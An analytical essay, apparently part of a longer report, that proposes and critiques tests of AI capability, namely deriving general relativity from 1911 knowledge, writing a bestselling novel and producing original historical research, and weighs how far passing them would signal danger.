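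Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported the proposal in October 2026 in an article titled *'It's Soon'*. The test is attractive because the cutoff keeps the answer out of the training data, while the judges already know what a correct answer looks like. Much of what the derivation requires was known by then. Einstein had published his first ideas on gravity and acceleration, mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory.

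The cutoff would be hard to enforce, because a later preface or an editor's footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer. Too little writing may also survive from before 1911 to train a strong model. If the experimenters ask for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity, they have supplied the question, and success would resemble solving a famous problem that somebody else had set. To test whether the model can choose its own question, they would have to ask something as open as what is wrong with physics, and accept that it might work on one of the many other puzzles of 1911.

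## The bestseller test: can AI write a book that many people buy?

Whether a book becomes a bestseller depends on buyers, who often choose books for reasons unrelated to the writing, whereas a proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid. In *Propel AI hands-on session* (2025), a handout for an informal forecasting class, Christopher Potts, who teaches at Stanford, asked small groups to score from 0 (no) to 100 (yes) the claim that by 2028 at least one novel "written by an AI" will have been on the New York Times bestseller list. He listed some evidence to help them. Models could process about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time in 2019 and 10 million in 2025, more than enough for a novel. But the habits that keep their prose coherent may hamper their creativity.

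The claim doesn't specify the exact deadline, how much a person may edit the book or which of the Times's many bestseller lists counts, but the handout invited each group to reword it.

As of December 2026, no novel known to be wholly AI-written has reached a major bestseller list. An AI detector flagged one novel that topped a national list, but its author denies using AI and nobody has proved otherwise.

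### What a place on a list measures

The New York Times collects sales figures each week from tens of thousands of shops and online retailers, according to a statement that beSpacific reposted. The Times keeps its sources secret to stop people from pressuring booksellers or gaming the lists. It wants the lists to show what individuals are buying, so it counts bulk orders only at its editors' discretion. A place on the list is therefore partly an editorial decision, which outsiders cannot check.

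The Times doesn't print sales figures beside its rankings, but the trade magazine Publishers Weekly does, using print sales that Circana tracks. In the week that ended on 26 July 2025, the hardcover novel in 25th place sold 4,123 copies (Publishers Weekly, 2025). On the list of 1 September, the novel in first place sold 54,516 copies and the one in second sold 17,243 (Publishers Weekly, *Hardcover Frontlist Fiction*, 2025). Both were new deluxe editions, which an author's existing fans buy in the first week.

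People can also buy a book's way onto the New York Times bestseller list. New England Public Media (2026) recounts how *The Discipline of Market Leaders*, a 1995 business book, got onto the list after its authors hired a firm to buy large numbers of copies. The Times then began to print a small dagger beside books with bulk sales. Michigan Public (2019) reported that one appeared that year beside a book by Donald Trump Jr. Buyers can avoid the dagger by keeping each order small. Jane Friedman's *Gaming the New York Times Bestseller List* describes *Handbook for Mortals*, a first book from a new publisher by an unknown author. Somebody phoned shops, asked whether they reported sales to the Times and placed large orders with those that did. The book entered the young adult list at number one, and the Times later removed it.

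Amazon's rankings are even easier to climb. The company ranks books by recent sales within thousands of categories and updates the rankings often, so a handful of orders can put a book at the top of a small category for an hour. In 2016, the book marketer Brent Underwood described in the New York Observer how a book consisting of a photograph of his foot became a number one bestseller after about three sales. An AI could already pass a test that accepts a number one rank in any Amazon category.

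### How much of a hit is luck

Even an honest bestseller list affects the sales it measures. *The Best-Seller List as Marketing Tool and Historical Fiction* points out that publishers and booksellers use the lists to sell more books, so early success brings more success. Measuring this effect would require releasing the same books several times into identical worlds. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with songs in their 2006 paper, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

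The experiment, known as Music Lab, gave 14,341 people a list of 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to a song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their choices were independent, and the researchers used each song's popularity in this group as a measure of its quality. The rest also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which started at zero.

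In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than among the people who chose independently. Which songs became hits also varied from world to world. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Watts later wrote in the New York Times Magazine that the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five.

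Visible popularity probably matters even more in real publishing, because it adds advertising, reviews and friends' recommendations, which the experiment left out. A single AI novel that fails to sell is therefore weak evidence that AI writes badly.

A single success can also mislead if there were many attempts. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* that the South African romance writer Coral Hart has produced 370 novels with AI since February 2025, or about four a week. Suppose each novel had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of becoming a hit. Hart would have a 3.6% chance of at least one hit, but a group of writers who together released 10,000 novels would have a 63% chance. A bestseller test should therefore limit the number of entries, or it will mostly measure how many books people upload.

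### Selling, pleasing and impressing

Sales figures don't show whether readers would think a book good if they didn't know who wrote it, or whether critics would rank it with the best, which is the standard in a well-known bet on a "Pulitzer-caliber" book. Many novels sell well without winning any praise, and prize-winners often sell few copies.

The most thorough evidence from blind comparisons comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked writers trained at leading American creative writing programmes to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, in up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task, including detailed instructions about content. Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, without labels, and chose which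 was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 people with similar training to the writers and 516 college-educated members of the public.

The researchers also fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT, which means that they trained it further, on the complete works of each of 30 of the authors. This changed the results a great deal:

| How often readers chose the AI excerpt | Trained readers | General readers |
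|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompt only | 27% | 57% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style, prompt only | 29% | 51% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

The paper gives its main results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. For example, it reports the 74% in the table as 8.16. This ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. Because the two odds are inverses, the ratio equals the square of the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. Odds of 74 to 26 are about 2.8 to 1, and 2.8 squared is about 8. The prompt-only percentages in the table come from reversing this calculation.

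Trained readers disliked the prompted excerpts partly because they were full of clichés, which fine-tuning largely removed. General readers preferred the AI's writing even with the clichés, which matters for a bestseller test because such readers buy most of the books. But general readers hardly agreed with one another, so an adjudicator would learn very little from a panel of five. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored about 0.1 on quality, while the trained readers scored 0.67 once the AI was fine-tuned.

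The study shows that AI could write an excellent page from a brief that people had prepared. A novel of 60,000 words is more than 130 times as long as the longest excerpt, and its plot and characters have to stay consistent. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a model could not yet do this unaided. Models have improved since then, and Hart told the news agency AFP that she can "now draft the whole book in one sequence". The human writers in the study also had to imitate another writer, which most of them would not choose to do in a competition.

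There is less evidence about critics. In a May 2026 blog post, Bransford (2026), a writer and publishing consultant, described a scandal over a prize-winning story with "all the hallmarks" of AI writing. If AI wrote the story, it impressed a literary jury, but those hallmarks don't prove that AI wrote it, and a story is much shorter than a novel.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that selling well and impressing critics call for different writing. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a book consists of rare expressions that already occur in a few other books, such as "cross my eyes and puff out my cheeks like a demented chipmunk". These expressions covered 41.6% of the text in bestselling self-published books with substantial AI text, 37.2% in those with none, and 19.1% in novels that had won or been nominated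 for major literary awards. This suggests that popular human fiction resembles AI fiction more than it resembles prize-winning fiction, at least in its phrasing, so a commercial hit would be little evidence of whether AI can write prize-winning fiction. The measure doesn't show that anybody copied a particular book.

### The record so far

The same study provides the best evidence of how well AI books sell. It covers 14,419 self-published novels that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran the full text of each through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a passage is AI-written, and counted a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than 25% of its passages. One in five books had substantial AI text. These books made up only 12.1% of sales around their launch, but their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in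 early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. None of the books came with a disclosure about whether it contained AI text.

The top-earning flagged book sold 80,431 copies in a year, or about 1,500 a week. That is enough for a very good living, but well short of the 4,123 printed copies that took 25th place in July 2025. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report that Hart sold roughly 50,000 copies of more than 200 novels in a year, an average of at most about 250 copies each.

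The disputed case is *Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance by H. M. Wolfe. Wolfe published it independently in December 2025 and sold 30,000 copies, and subscribers to Amazon's lending service read 22.3 million pages of it, according to Pan Macmillan's *Tor Bramble have acquired the phenomenal indie author H. M. Wolfe*. The American rights then sold for a seven-figure sum. In August 2026 the novel topped the Publishers Weekly hardcover fiction list, reproduced in Associated Press' *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW* (2026). It entered the independent bookshops' list at number ten that month, according to Authorlink's *The Indie Bestsellers List* (2026).

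Shortly before the hardcover came out, Will Oremus reported in The Atlantic that Pangram had rated the book about 60% AI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) quotes his admission that there is "no definitive proof". It also quotes the computer scientist Mohit Iyyer, who considers such a score "almost statistically impossible" for a wholly human book. Wolfe denies the allegation, and many readers on BookTok, TikTok's book community, defended her. Bransford called the article "deeply irresponsible".

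Iyyer's argument is strong if the detector's mistakes are independent, since a program that rarely errs on one passage would almost never err on most of a book. But a single author wrote all the passages, so if something in that author's style causes errors, it may do so on every page. The score also counts every passage that Pangram does not label as human, which could include passages that a person wrote and an AI polished. A low score wouldn't show that a book is free of AI text either, because in the blind study Pangram detected 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. This evidence is therefore not enough to count *Daggermouth* as an AI bestseller, and even if the score were accurate, a person would have written much of the book.

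Publishers now cancel books on suspicion of AI use. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in March 2026 Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, a day after The New York Times presented evidence that it was AI-generated. The Times described it as apparently the first novel that a major publisher had pulled for this reason, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*. In July agents called off the sale of a novel to the publisher Minotaur because they could no longer "authenticate" that a person had written it. In November the German publisher Rowohlt dropped a novel by Thélyson Orélien, citing undisclosed AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

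If the suspicions are correct, AI text has already got past professional editors more than once. The cancellations also make the absence of an AI bestseller harder to interpret. It is partly due to publishers' rules, since a book that its publisher withdraws cannot reach a bestseller list however good it is.

AI has succeeded faster in music than in books, but on small charts. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart with about 3,000 downloads. Few people still pay to download songs, so first place on that chart took fewer sales than 25th place among hardcover novels. The same month Xania Monet, an AI singer, entered Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart at number 30, but that chart counts radio plays rather than sales. A poet, Telisha Jones, writes Monet's lyrics and uses the music generator Suno for the rest, so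 the song would fail any test that excludes human authorship. In January 2026 the Swedish official chart excluded a largely AI-made song that had been streamed about five million times, so chart rules can hide a popular AI song just as a publisher can hide a book.

### A version that would be hard to game

A better version of Potts's claim has to deal with bulk orders, fame, luck and secret human help. This one also allows for the chance that nobody tries:

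> By 31 December 2029 an AI system will write a novel of at least 60,000 words from a prompt of at most 200 words. The novel will sell at least 4,000 printed copies in the United States, by Circana's count, in each of eight weeks after its first month on sale. Its developer may enter at most five novels and must name them to an adjudicator before publication. Each will appear under a new pen name with at most $50,000 of advertising. People may correct one word in 200 but may not choose among drafts. Each book will carry a note that its author may be a person or a machine, and the adjudicator will reveal the answer after the count. If a novel succeeds, I will raise my probability that AI causes a catastrophe before 2050 from 2% to about 2.6%. If none does, I will lower it to about 1%. If no developer enters, the test is void.

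**Disclosure.** A label saying "written by AI" would attract some buyers out of curiosity and drive others away, and either effect would distort the measurement. Complete silence would deceive readers and might lead the publisher to cancel the book. The note is a compromise, and it works best if the publisher also prints it in several human novels, so that readers can't use it to identify the AI's book.

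Editors work on human bestsellers, so banning all human edits would hold AI to a stricter standard than people. A limit of one word in 200 would allow 300 changed words in a 60,000-word novel, enough to fix misspelt names but not to rewrite a dull ending.

The test counts copies sold instead of relying on the Times bestseller list, because the Times's editors can leave a book off and a weak seller can get on in a quiet week. It ignores the first month, when advance orders and advertising matter most. Faking the result would require buying 32,000 copies, which would cost $960,000 at $30 each. A large AI company could afford that, so the adjudicator should also check whether sales are concentrated in a few shops.

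Authors accused of using AI have to prove that a person did the work. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country*, offered drafts, handwritten notes and research. In this test the likely fraud is the opposite, where a company hires a good novelist and credits the machine. Saved drafts would not expose this, since the company could fabricate them afterwards. The adjudicator should therefore enter the prompt, watch the system write the novel and compare the output with the printed book word by word. Running the same prompt a few more times would help rule out a fluke.

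### Does mass appeal show a power to persuade?

The best argument for treating a bestseller as a sign of danger is that an AI might do great harm by persuading people to do things for it. A novelist who can hold a million strangers' attention for ten hours has to predict what they will hope for, fear and believe. Some novels have also changed what people did. Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* (1906), about workers in Chicago's meat-packing plants, helped bring about American food safety laws within months.

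AI can change people's opinions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well 19 models persuaded 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' statements less accurate.

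These results support the worry about persuasion, but they are weak evidence that AI could write a bestseller. The models in both experiments replied to one person at a time and could answer each objection, which a printed novel cannot do. In the British experiment, instructing a model to supply facts and evidence persuaded people more than instructing it to tell stories, even though storytelling is closer to a novelist's work.

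People who buy a romance are getting what they already wanted. To persuade them, the book would have to lead them to do something they would not otherwise have done. A book can sell well without persuading readers of what its author intended. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win readers over to socialism, but they demanded cleaner meat. *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found that stories shift beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, but the effects were small, with correlations of around 0.2, and few of the studies had measured behaviour.

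Because this link is weak, the criterion sets the probability of such a novel appearing by the deadline at 0.8 if AI is on a dangerous course and 0.6 if it is on a benign one, a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. Someone who thinks that selling novels and manipulating people draw on the same skill should choose a probability below 0.6 for the benign case and accept a larger change of belief.

An experiment could directly test whether an AI that can write a popular novel can also change what people do. The AI would write two versions of the same novel, one of them designed to get readers to donate to a particular charity. Researchers would distribute the versions at random, ask readers how much they enjoyed the book, and compare donations a month later. If readers enjoyed both versions equally and donated the same amount, the novel's popularity would be poor evidence that the AI could change what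 people do.

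## The history test: can AI do original historical research?

A historian who writes an original article has to find sources, read them, work out when and where they originated, judge how far to trust them, and argue for an interpretation no other historian has offered. By December 2026 AI could read old English handwriting about as well as an expert, and it had solved at least one small research problem with very little help. Nobody has yet shown that it can produce a new interpretation that specialists accept, partly because nobody has run a fair test.

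Anyone can check a transcription by comparing it with the page, but there is no such check on how someone judges sources and argues from them. Suppose a prison register records that a man confessed to theft. Even if the entry is accurate, the man may have confessed because a guard beat him, and the register would look the same either way. To judge whether the confession was forced, a historian turns to other sources, which have faults of their own, and to a general sense of how such prisons worked. Two competent historians can read the same papers and disagree, and a letter that turns up next year may show that both were wrong. A program can certify a mathematical proof because its validity doesn't depend on such judgments or on evidence that may turn up later.

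### Finding the sources

The best-documented success concerns an anonymous sketchbook of a journey from Montreal to the Great Lakes in 1808. The Canadian historian Mark Humphries had tried for years to identify the artist. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026), he describes giving the problem to OpenAI's newest model before its release, with minimal prompting. After 22 minutes it named the Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British army.

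Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) sets out the evidence. A fur trader's diary mentions that Chabot left Montreal for the interior on 6 June 1808, which fits the dates in the sketchbook. A footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis refers to a diary that Chabot kept on the journey, and the model predicted that this diary would confirm its answer. Chabot's diary was on microfilm, so Humphries ordered copies. Its handwriting matched the captions in the sketchbook. In the entry for 18 June, Chabot writes that he made a sketch at Fort St. Joseph and describes the view of the fort that appears in the book.

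Two people had already made this discovery, though Humphries had thought it unlikely that a person could have replicated it. In *The Implications of Fast History* (2026), he reports that Abe Zettek, a museum curator, and his colleague Shawn Patterson had identified Chabot two years earlier, and that Zettek later found the diary too. They had not published their findings or posted them online, so the model almost certainly didn't copy them. A criterion for original research should therefore specify whether a finding must be new to everyone or only new to the literature, as this one was.

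The case also shows how much such research depends on what is online. Archives have digitised only a small part of their holdings, and the model could find Chabot's diary only because somebody had cited it in a thesis. A letter in an uncatalogued box has no such citation. Digital collections have also favoured print over handwriting, so they are not a fair sample of what archives hold. A system that works only from digitised text may therefore conclude that nobody wrote about a subject when the relevant documents simply have not been scanned. A model can also miss a source that is easy to trace. When Humphries gave the same problem to Anthropic's Fable 5.2, it also named Chabot but did not find the diary, so its answer remained a plausible guess.

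*AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) describes another success, in which GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, deciphered a German Enigma message from July 1941 that had defeated previous attempts. The model apparently found a note on a website about related messages in the German federal archives. Frode Weierud, a historian of codebreaking, was still trying to work out from the logs how it had obtained some of the files it cited. Judging a case like this would require a record of the system's work, as judging AI proofs does, and that record would have to include every file the system opened.

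Benjamin Breen, a historian, thinks AI does best when experts have already identified a problem, the sources are digitised, and the answer can be clearly proved or disproved. The sketchbook and the Enigma message nearly fit this description. Some of Humphries's readers objected that identifying an artist isn't typical of what historians do. Humphries replied that Zettek, a professional, had been working on the same problem. That shows the task is real historical work, but it has one right answer, while most questions historians argue about have several defensible ones.

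### Reading the handwriting

Humphries and his colleague Lianne Leddy have measured transcription more carefully than anyone has measured the later steps. For *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* (2025), they used about 10,000 words from 50 English-language documents of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including letters, legal papers, minutes and journals. They chose documents that were probably not in the training data. The last row of the table comes from a 2026 follow-up, *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*.

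| System | Words wrong, strict count | Words wrong, ignoring punctuation and capitals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model, November 2025 | 23.5% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, checked against two other models and by a person | 3.5% | 0.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro got 1.7% of characters wrong, or 0.7% if punctuation and capitals don't count. Experienced typists get about 1% wrong when they copy typewritten pages, which are much easier to read than the pages Gemini transcribed. Most of Gemini's errors replaced what was on the page with something more probable, such as the modern spelling of a word.

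Different models tend to make different mistakes, and the follow-up used this to find errors. Humphries compared Gemini's transcription with those of two other models and found 374 disagreements. A person who checked only these, about 4% of the text, would catch 106 of Gemini's 139 errors. All three models made the same mistake in the other 33 places.

Some documents can be checked for errors using only the information in them. GPT-6.2 Astra corrected an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's ledger by testing whether the quantities, prices and totals added up. Few sources can be checked this way, and Humphries notes in *The Sugar Loaf Test* that most knowledge work has no comparable automated check.

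Omissions are harder to catch than misreadings. *The Machine’s Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a year of reading the records of Havana's royal prison with an AI model. The model was mostly accurate, but it typically erred by leaving something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the line that recorded a prisoner's death. A reader can catch an invented detail by looking for it in the source, but has to reread the page to find an omission. Comparing models reveals an omission only if at least one of them included the missing line.

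### Dating and placing a document

The best evidence on this step comes from Aeneas, a program that Google DeepMind built for Latin inscriptions. Many inscriptions are broken, undated or far from where they were carved. Aeneas suggests missing words, a date and a place of origin, and finds similar inscriptions for comparison. *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2025) reports that Aeneas's dates fell 13 years from the ranges historians had assigned. A historian still has to choose among the suggested restorations. The top 20 included the correct one 73% of the time for gaps of up to ten characters, and 58% of the time when the length of the gap was unknown, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Aeneas AI helps historians quickly restore and interpret Roman inscriptions*.

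Twenty-three historians tried Aeneas on realistic research tasks. They found the similar inscriptions it retrieved useful as a starting point in 90% of cases, and their confidence rose by 44%. Their performance also improved, and with Aeneas they restored texts and identified places of origin better than either they or the program did alone.

The researchers also gave Aeneas the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his achievements. Scholars dispute its date, and Aeneas returned two likely periods, 10–1 BCE and 10–20 CE, which match the two main theories. This summarizes the disagreement well, but a historian would need a new argument to settle it.

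More recent systems apply the same idea to people. *AI Historian* (2026) presents a group of AI agents that collect clues about historical figures, with dates, from scattered texts and show where the figures' activities overlapped. Historians then return to the original texts and decide whether an overlap matters.

### Weighing evidence and making an argument

Early benchmarks mostly tested knowledge. HiST-LLM, published in 2024, drew on a databank of past societies. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), the benchmark contained 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies. The best model at the time, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. HistBench, from 2025, has 414 questions, some of which involve manuscripts and images. An agent built for the purpose answered about 28% of the questions correctly on its first attempt. Both results are for models now several generations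 old.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing judgement. Historians wrote 400 questions about China's imperial examinations, which selected officials for more than 1,300 years, and an average of 27 marking criteria for each question. Of 18 models, the best scored about 28 out of 100 on the main tasks, and GPT-5.2 scored 14 even when it could reason at length. The models did worst at bringing conflicting views together. Most met no more than 12% of the criteria for this, and the best met 23%.

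These scores probably understate what AI can do now. The models date from 2025 and answered mainly from memory, whereas no historian would write an article that way. About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test. The best models were competitive with them on questions that required reasoning, but on questions about terms and facts they were far behind historians with access to books. The marking is also open to question, because DeepSeek-R1, the AI model that graded the answers, was itself tested and came second. Its marks did correlate fairly well with those of historians (0.77).

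A more basic limit is that the benchmark's developers had to discard questions too contested for stable marking criteria, because marking requires an answer key. New interpretations usually concern such questions, so no benchmark with fixed answers can test the last step, which is to produce a new interpretation.

Historians' experiences are mixed. In *The Presence of Absence*, Lorna Waddington (2026) recounts asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938. It named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author. It correctly pointed to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, but in a later session it denied that the mention existed. In a third session it offered a "scholarly resource" that was actually a neo-Nazi edition. Waddington caught these errors only because she already knew the material. She isn't hostile to the technology,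 which has also led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she hadn't known about.

Other historians object to the whole idea. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* reports a study by Jan Burzlaff, who asked ChatGPT to summarise survivors' testimony. It left out how one mother cut her finger to give her dying child drops of blood, a serious failure of judgement about what matters. But Burzlaff also says that historical writing a machine can do "was never historical enough". No result could count against that claim, because any success would show only that the task was too easy. Hitchcock (2026), in *History is a human craft*, argues instead that historians have a duty to interpret the past themselves. That may well be right, but it is a claim about what people should do, not a prediction that an AI would fail.

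### Invented citations

Until recently, checking the footnotes was a quick way to spot AI-written history. The historian Cameron Blevins writes in *Generative AI and History in 2025* that at the end of 2024, chatbots often returned links to sources that did not exist. In September 2025 he asked ChatGPT's "Deep Research" feature, which searches the web and writes a report, for an essay on scholarship about the American state in the West. It produced 7,000 words in six minutes, with no invented citations. He thought the essay was in some respects better than any such essay he had written as a doctoral student.

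The model's citations could also be indirect. For one well-known article, it cited a blog post that excerpted another post, which summarised a discussion of the article. Blevins attributes this to journals' paywalls, which the model couldn't easily get past. A reader who checked only whether the cited post existed would have missed the problem.

One essay with no invented citations doesn't establish how often research agents invent them. If one citation in 100 were invented, an essay with 50 citations would still have about a 60% chance of containing none. A checker would have to look up about 300 citations and find no invented ones before concluding with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%.

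### Why journals cannot settle the question

Publication in a good journal seems a natural test, and no history journal is known to have accepted an article written by an AI. As with novels, though, this is weak evidence of inability, because some journals forbid such articles. Economic History Review's *EHR AI Policy* (2026) allows authors to use AI to collect and analyse data and to correct their language, but not to write the submission or develop its argument. Editors may reject a paper on suspicion and ask the society that runs the journal to suspend the author's membership.

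AI-written history could also succeed without readers knowing that AI wrote it. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, reports that in two months reputable journals sent him three papers to review that he considered largely or substantially AI-generated, all with too little disclosure or none. These were not history journals, and he judged the papers by their style, but authors have the same incentives in every field. A usable test needs reviewers who have agreed to take part.

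### A test with a newly opened archive

The simplest way to rule out contamination is to use documents that were not public when the developer trained the model. Britain's National Archives keeps many government files closed for twenty years, and historians often know which files are due for release.

*Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests using such releases to test historians. Before the files open, historians would write down what they expect to find and how confident they are. A correct interpretation of the known evidence should also hold for some of the evidence not yet seen. One historian, for example, concluded that the friendship between Churchill and Roosevelt had effectively settled the dispute over Britain's First World War debts, but archival work later showed that the debts caused friction for decades. The model's prediction about Chabot's diary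 was a successful forecast of the same kind.

A criterion for AI could combine new files with ordinary peer review:

> By 31 December 2029 an AI system will write ten research articles of about 8,000 words, each on a different set of government files that opened after its developer finished training it. For each article it will have one month, $5,000 of computing, a university library's subscriptions and up to 500 pages of copies from other archives. People may scan and deliver documents but may not suggest questions, sources or changes. Ten historians will each write an article on one of the same sets of files. Three specialists will review each article without knowing who or what wrote it. At least six of the AI's articles will win recommendations to publish from two or more reviewers, and a check of every citation will find no invented source. If this happens, I will raise my probability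 that AI causes a catastrophe before 2050 from 2% to about 3%. If it does not, I will lower it to about 0.5%. If no developer enters, or if most of the historians' articles fail, the test is void.

The historians' articles show whether the reviewers are applying a reasonable standard. They also make the AI's work harder to spot, though reviewers may still recognise its style. Afterwards, the organisers should ask each reviewer to guess which articles the AI wrote. If the guesses are mostly right, the review was not really blind.

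Scanning is cheap enough to leave out of the budget, and transcription costs little more. At the one cent or so a page that Humphries reported for Gemini 3 Pro, a system could transcribe 50,000 pages for about $500. The allowance for ordering copies matters more because it lets the AI follow a footnote to a microfilm, as Humphries did for the model.

Checkers should confirm that each source exists, contains the quoted words and supports the claim. They should check the historians' citations in the same way, since historians also make mistakes. Ten articles with 60 citations each would provide 600 to check. If one citation in 200 were invented on average, the chance of finding none among the 600 would be only about 5%.

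Checking an article's citations won't reveal what its author left out. So before the reviews begin, an archivist who knows the files could list the documents that any careful account must address, and the reviewers could then check each article against the list.

The organisers could also test prediction by holding back part of each set of files until the AI and the historian have predicted what it will show. The test needs the historians' predictions for comparison, because experts may not predict well. Gill and colleagues cite research in which social scientists forecast changes in society during the first year of the pandemic no better than ordinary Americans did.

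### How many articles and reviewers are enough

A single article could pass because it found a lenient reviewer. Suppose that a reviewer would recommend a weak system's article 30% of the time and a strong system's article 70% of the time. With three reviewers, the weak article needs the approval of all three, which has a probability of 0.3³ = 0.027, or of exactly two, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189. Its chance of passing is therefore still about 22%. More articles make a much larger difference:

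| Articles | Reviewers for each | Articles that must pass | Chance that a weak system passes | Chance that a strong system passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 7% | 93% |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 1% | 96% |

These figures assume that reviewers err independently, but fluent prose might mislead all three in the same way. In the worst case they would always agree, and three reviewers would be no more reliable than one. A weak system would then have about a 5% chance of passing with ten articles, but a 30% chance with one article, however many people read it. Organisers with a limited number of reviewers should therefore spread them over more articles.

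Ten articles by AI and ten by historians, with three reviews each, require 60 reviews, or four from each of 15 specialists. That is a lot of reading, so the organisers would have to pay the reviewers. They should also choose files on unrelated subjects, because otherwise one misunderstanding about how a ministry worked could make several articles fail.

### Does skill with scattered evidence matter for harm?

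A pass would show that AI can use documents it had never seen to produce work that specialists consider worth publishing. It would not show that the interpretations are true, since reviewers sometimes approve articles that later turn out to be wrong. It would also be weak evidence of how well AI can do the parts of the job that the test leaves out, such as persuading a family to open its private papers. In *The Historian in the Age of AI*, Campbell (2025) makes the related argument that a Microsoft report misrepresents what historians typically do. The report ranked historians second among all professions for "AI applicability".

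The skill has obvious harmful uses. To identify Chabot, the model linked an anonymous work to a named person through dates, places and a passing mention in someone else's diary. A government could use the same method to identify an anonymous critic, and living people usually leave far more traces than an aristocrat did in 1808. The Enigma result shows that a stray note can help expose a secret message. An AI that can build an honest case from real documents could also build a misleading one by leaving out whatever doesn't fit, and checking the footnotes wouldn't reveal the omissions.

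But historical research is easier than many harmful tasks in one important respect. Although its sources may be biased or forged, their authors are usually dead and cannot change their behaviour when investigated, whereas a dissident can move, stop writing or plant false clues. Researchers could measure an AI's ability to identify dissidents more directly by having it try to identify volunteers who write anonymously online and take precautions.

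The skill is also useful to archivists, journalists, detectives and courts, so developers have good reasons to build it even if AI never becomes dangerous. Under the criterion, a pass therefore has a probability of 0.9 if AI is on a dangerous course and 0.6 if it is on a benign one. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, slightly higher than the 1.33 for a bestselling novel, because finding out what people want to hide is closer to a harmful act than entertaining them.

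## Does passing these tests show that an AI is dangerous?

An AI that proves a theorem or writes a bestseller has shown that it can do something difficult, but it takes several more steps to conclude that it is dangerous. Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, supplied an important one. He wrote that an AI able to destroy the world would at some earlier point be "really damned impressive". The full argument has four premises:

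1. To cause a catastrophe that people are trying to prevent, an AI would have to defeat human defences, which takes broad skill.
2. An AI with such broad skill would do impressive things before it did catastrophic ones.
3. Proving theorems, writing bestsellers and doing historical research are signs of broad skill.
4. An AI with broad skill would use it to do great harm, or somebody else would.

Aaronson supposed that a language model smart enough to be terrifying would also be smart enough to prove deep theorems, perhaps including the Riemann hypothesis. The tests rely on the reverse, that a model capable of such impressive work is dangerous. This doesn't follow, because a harmless model might be capable of it too.

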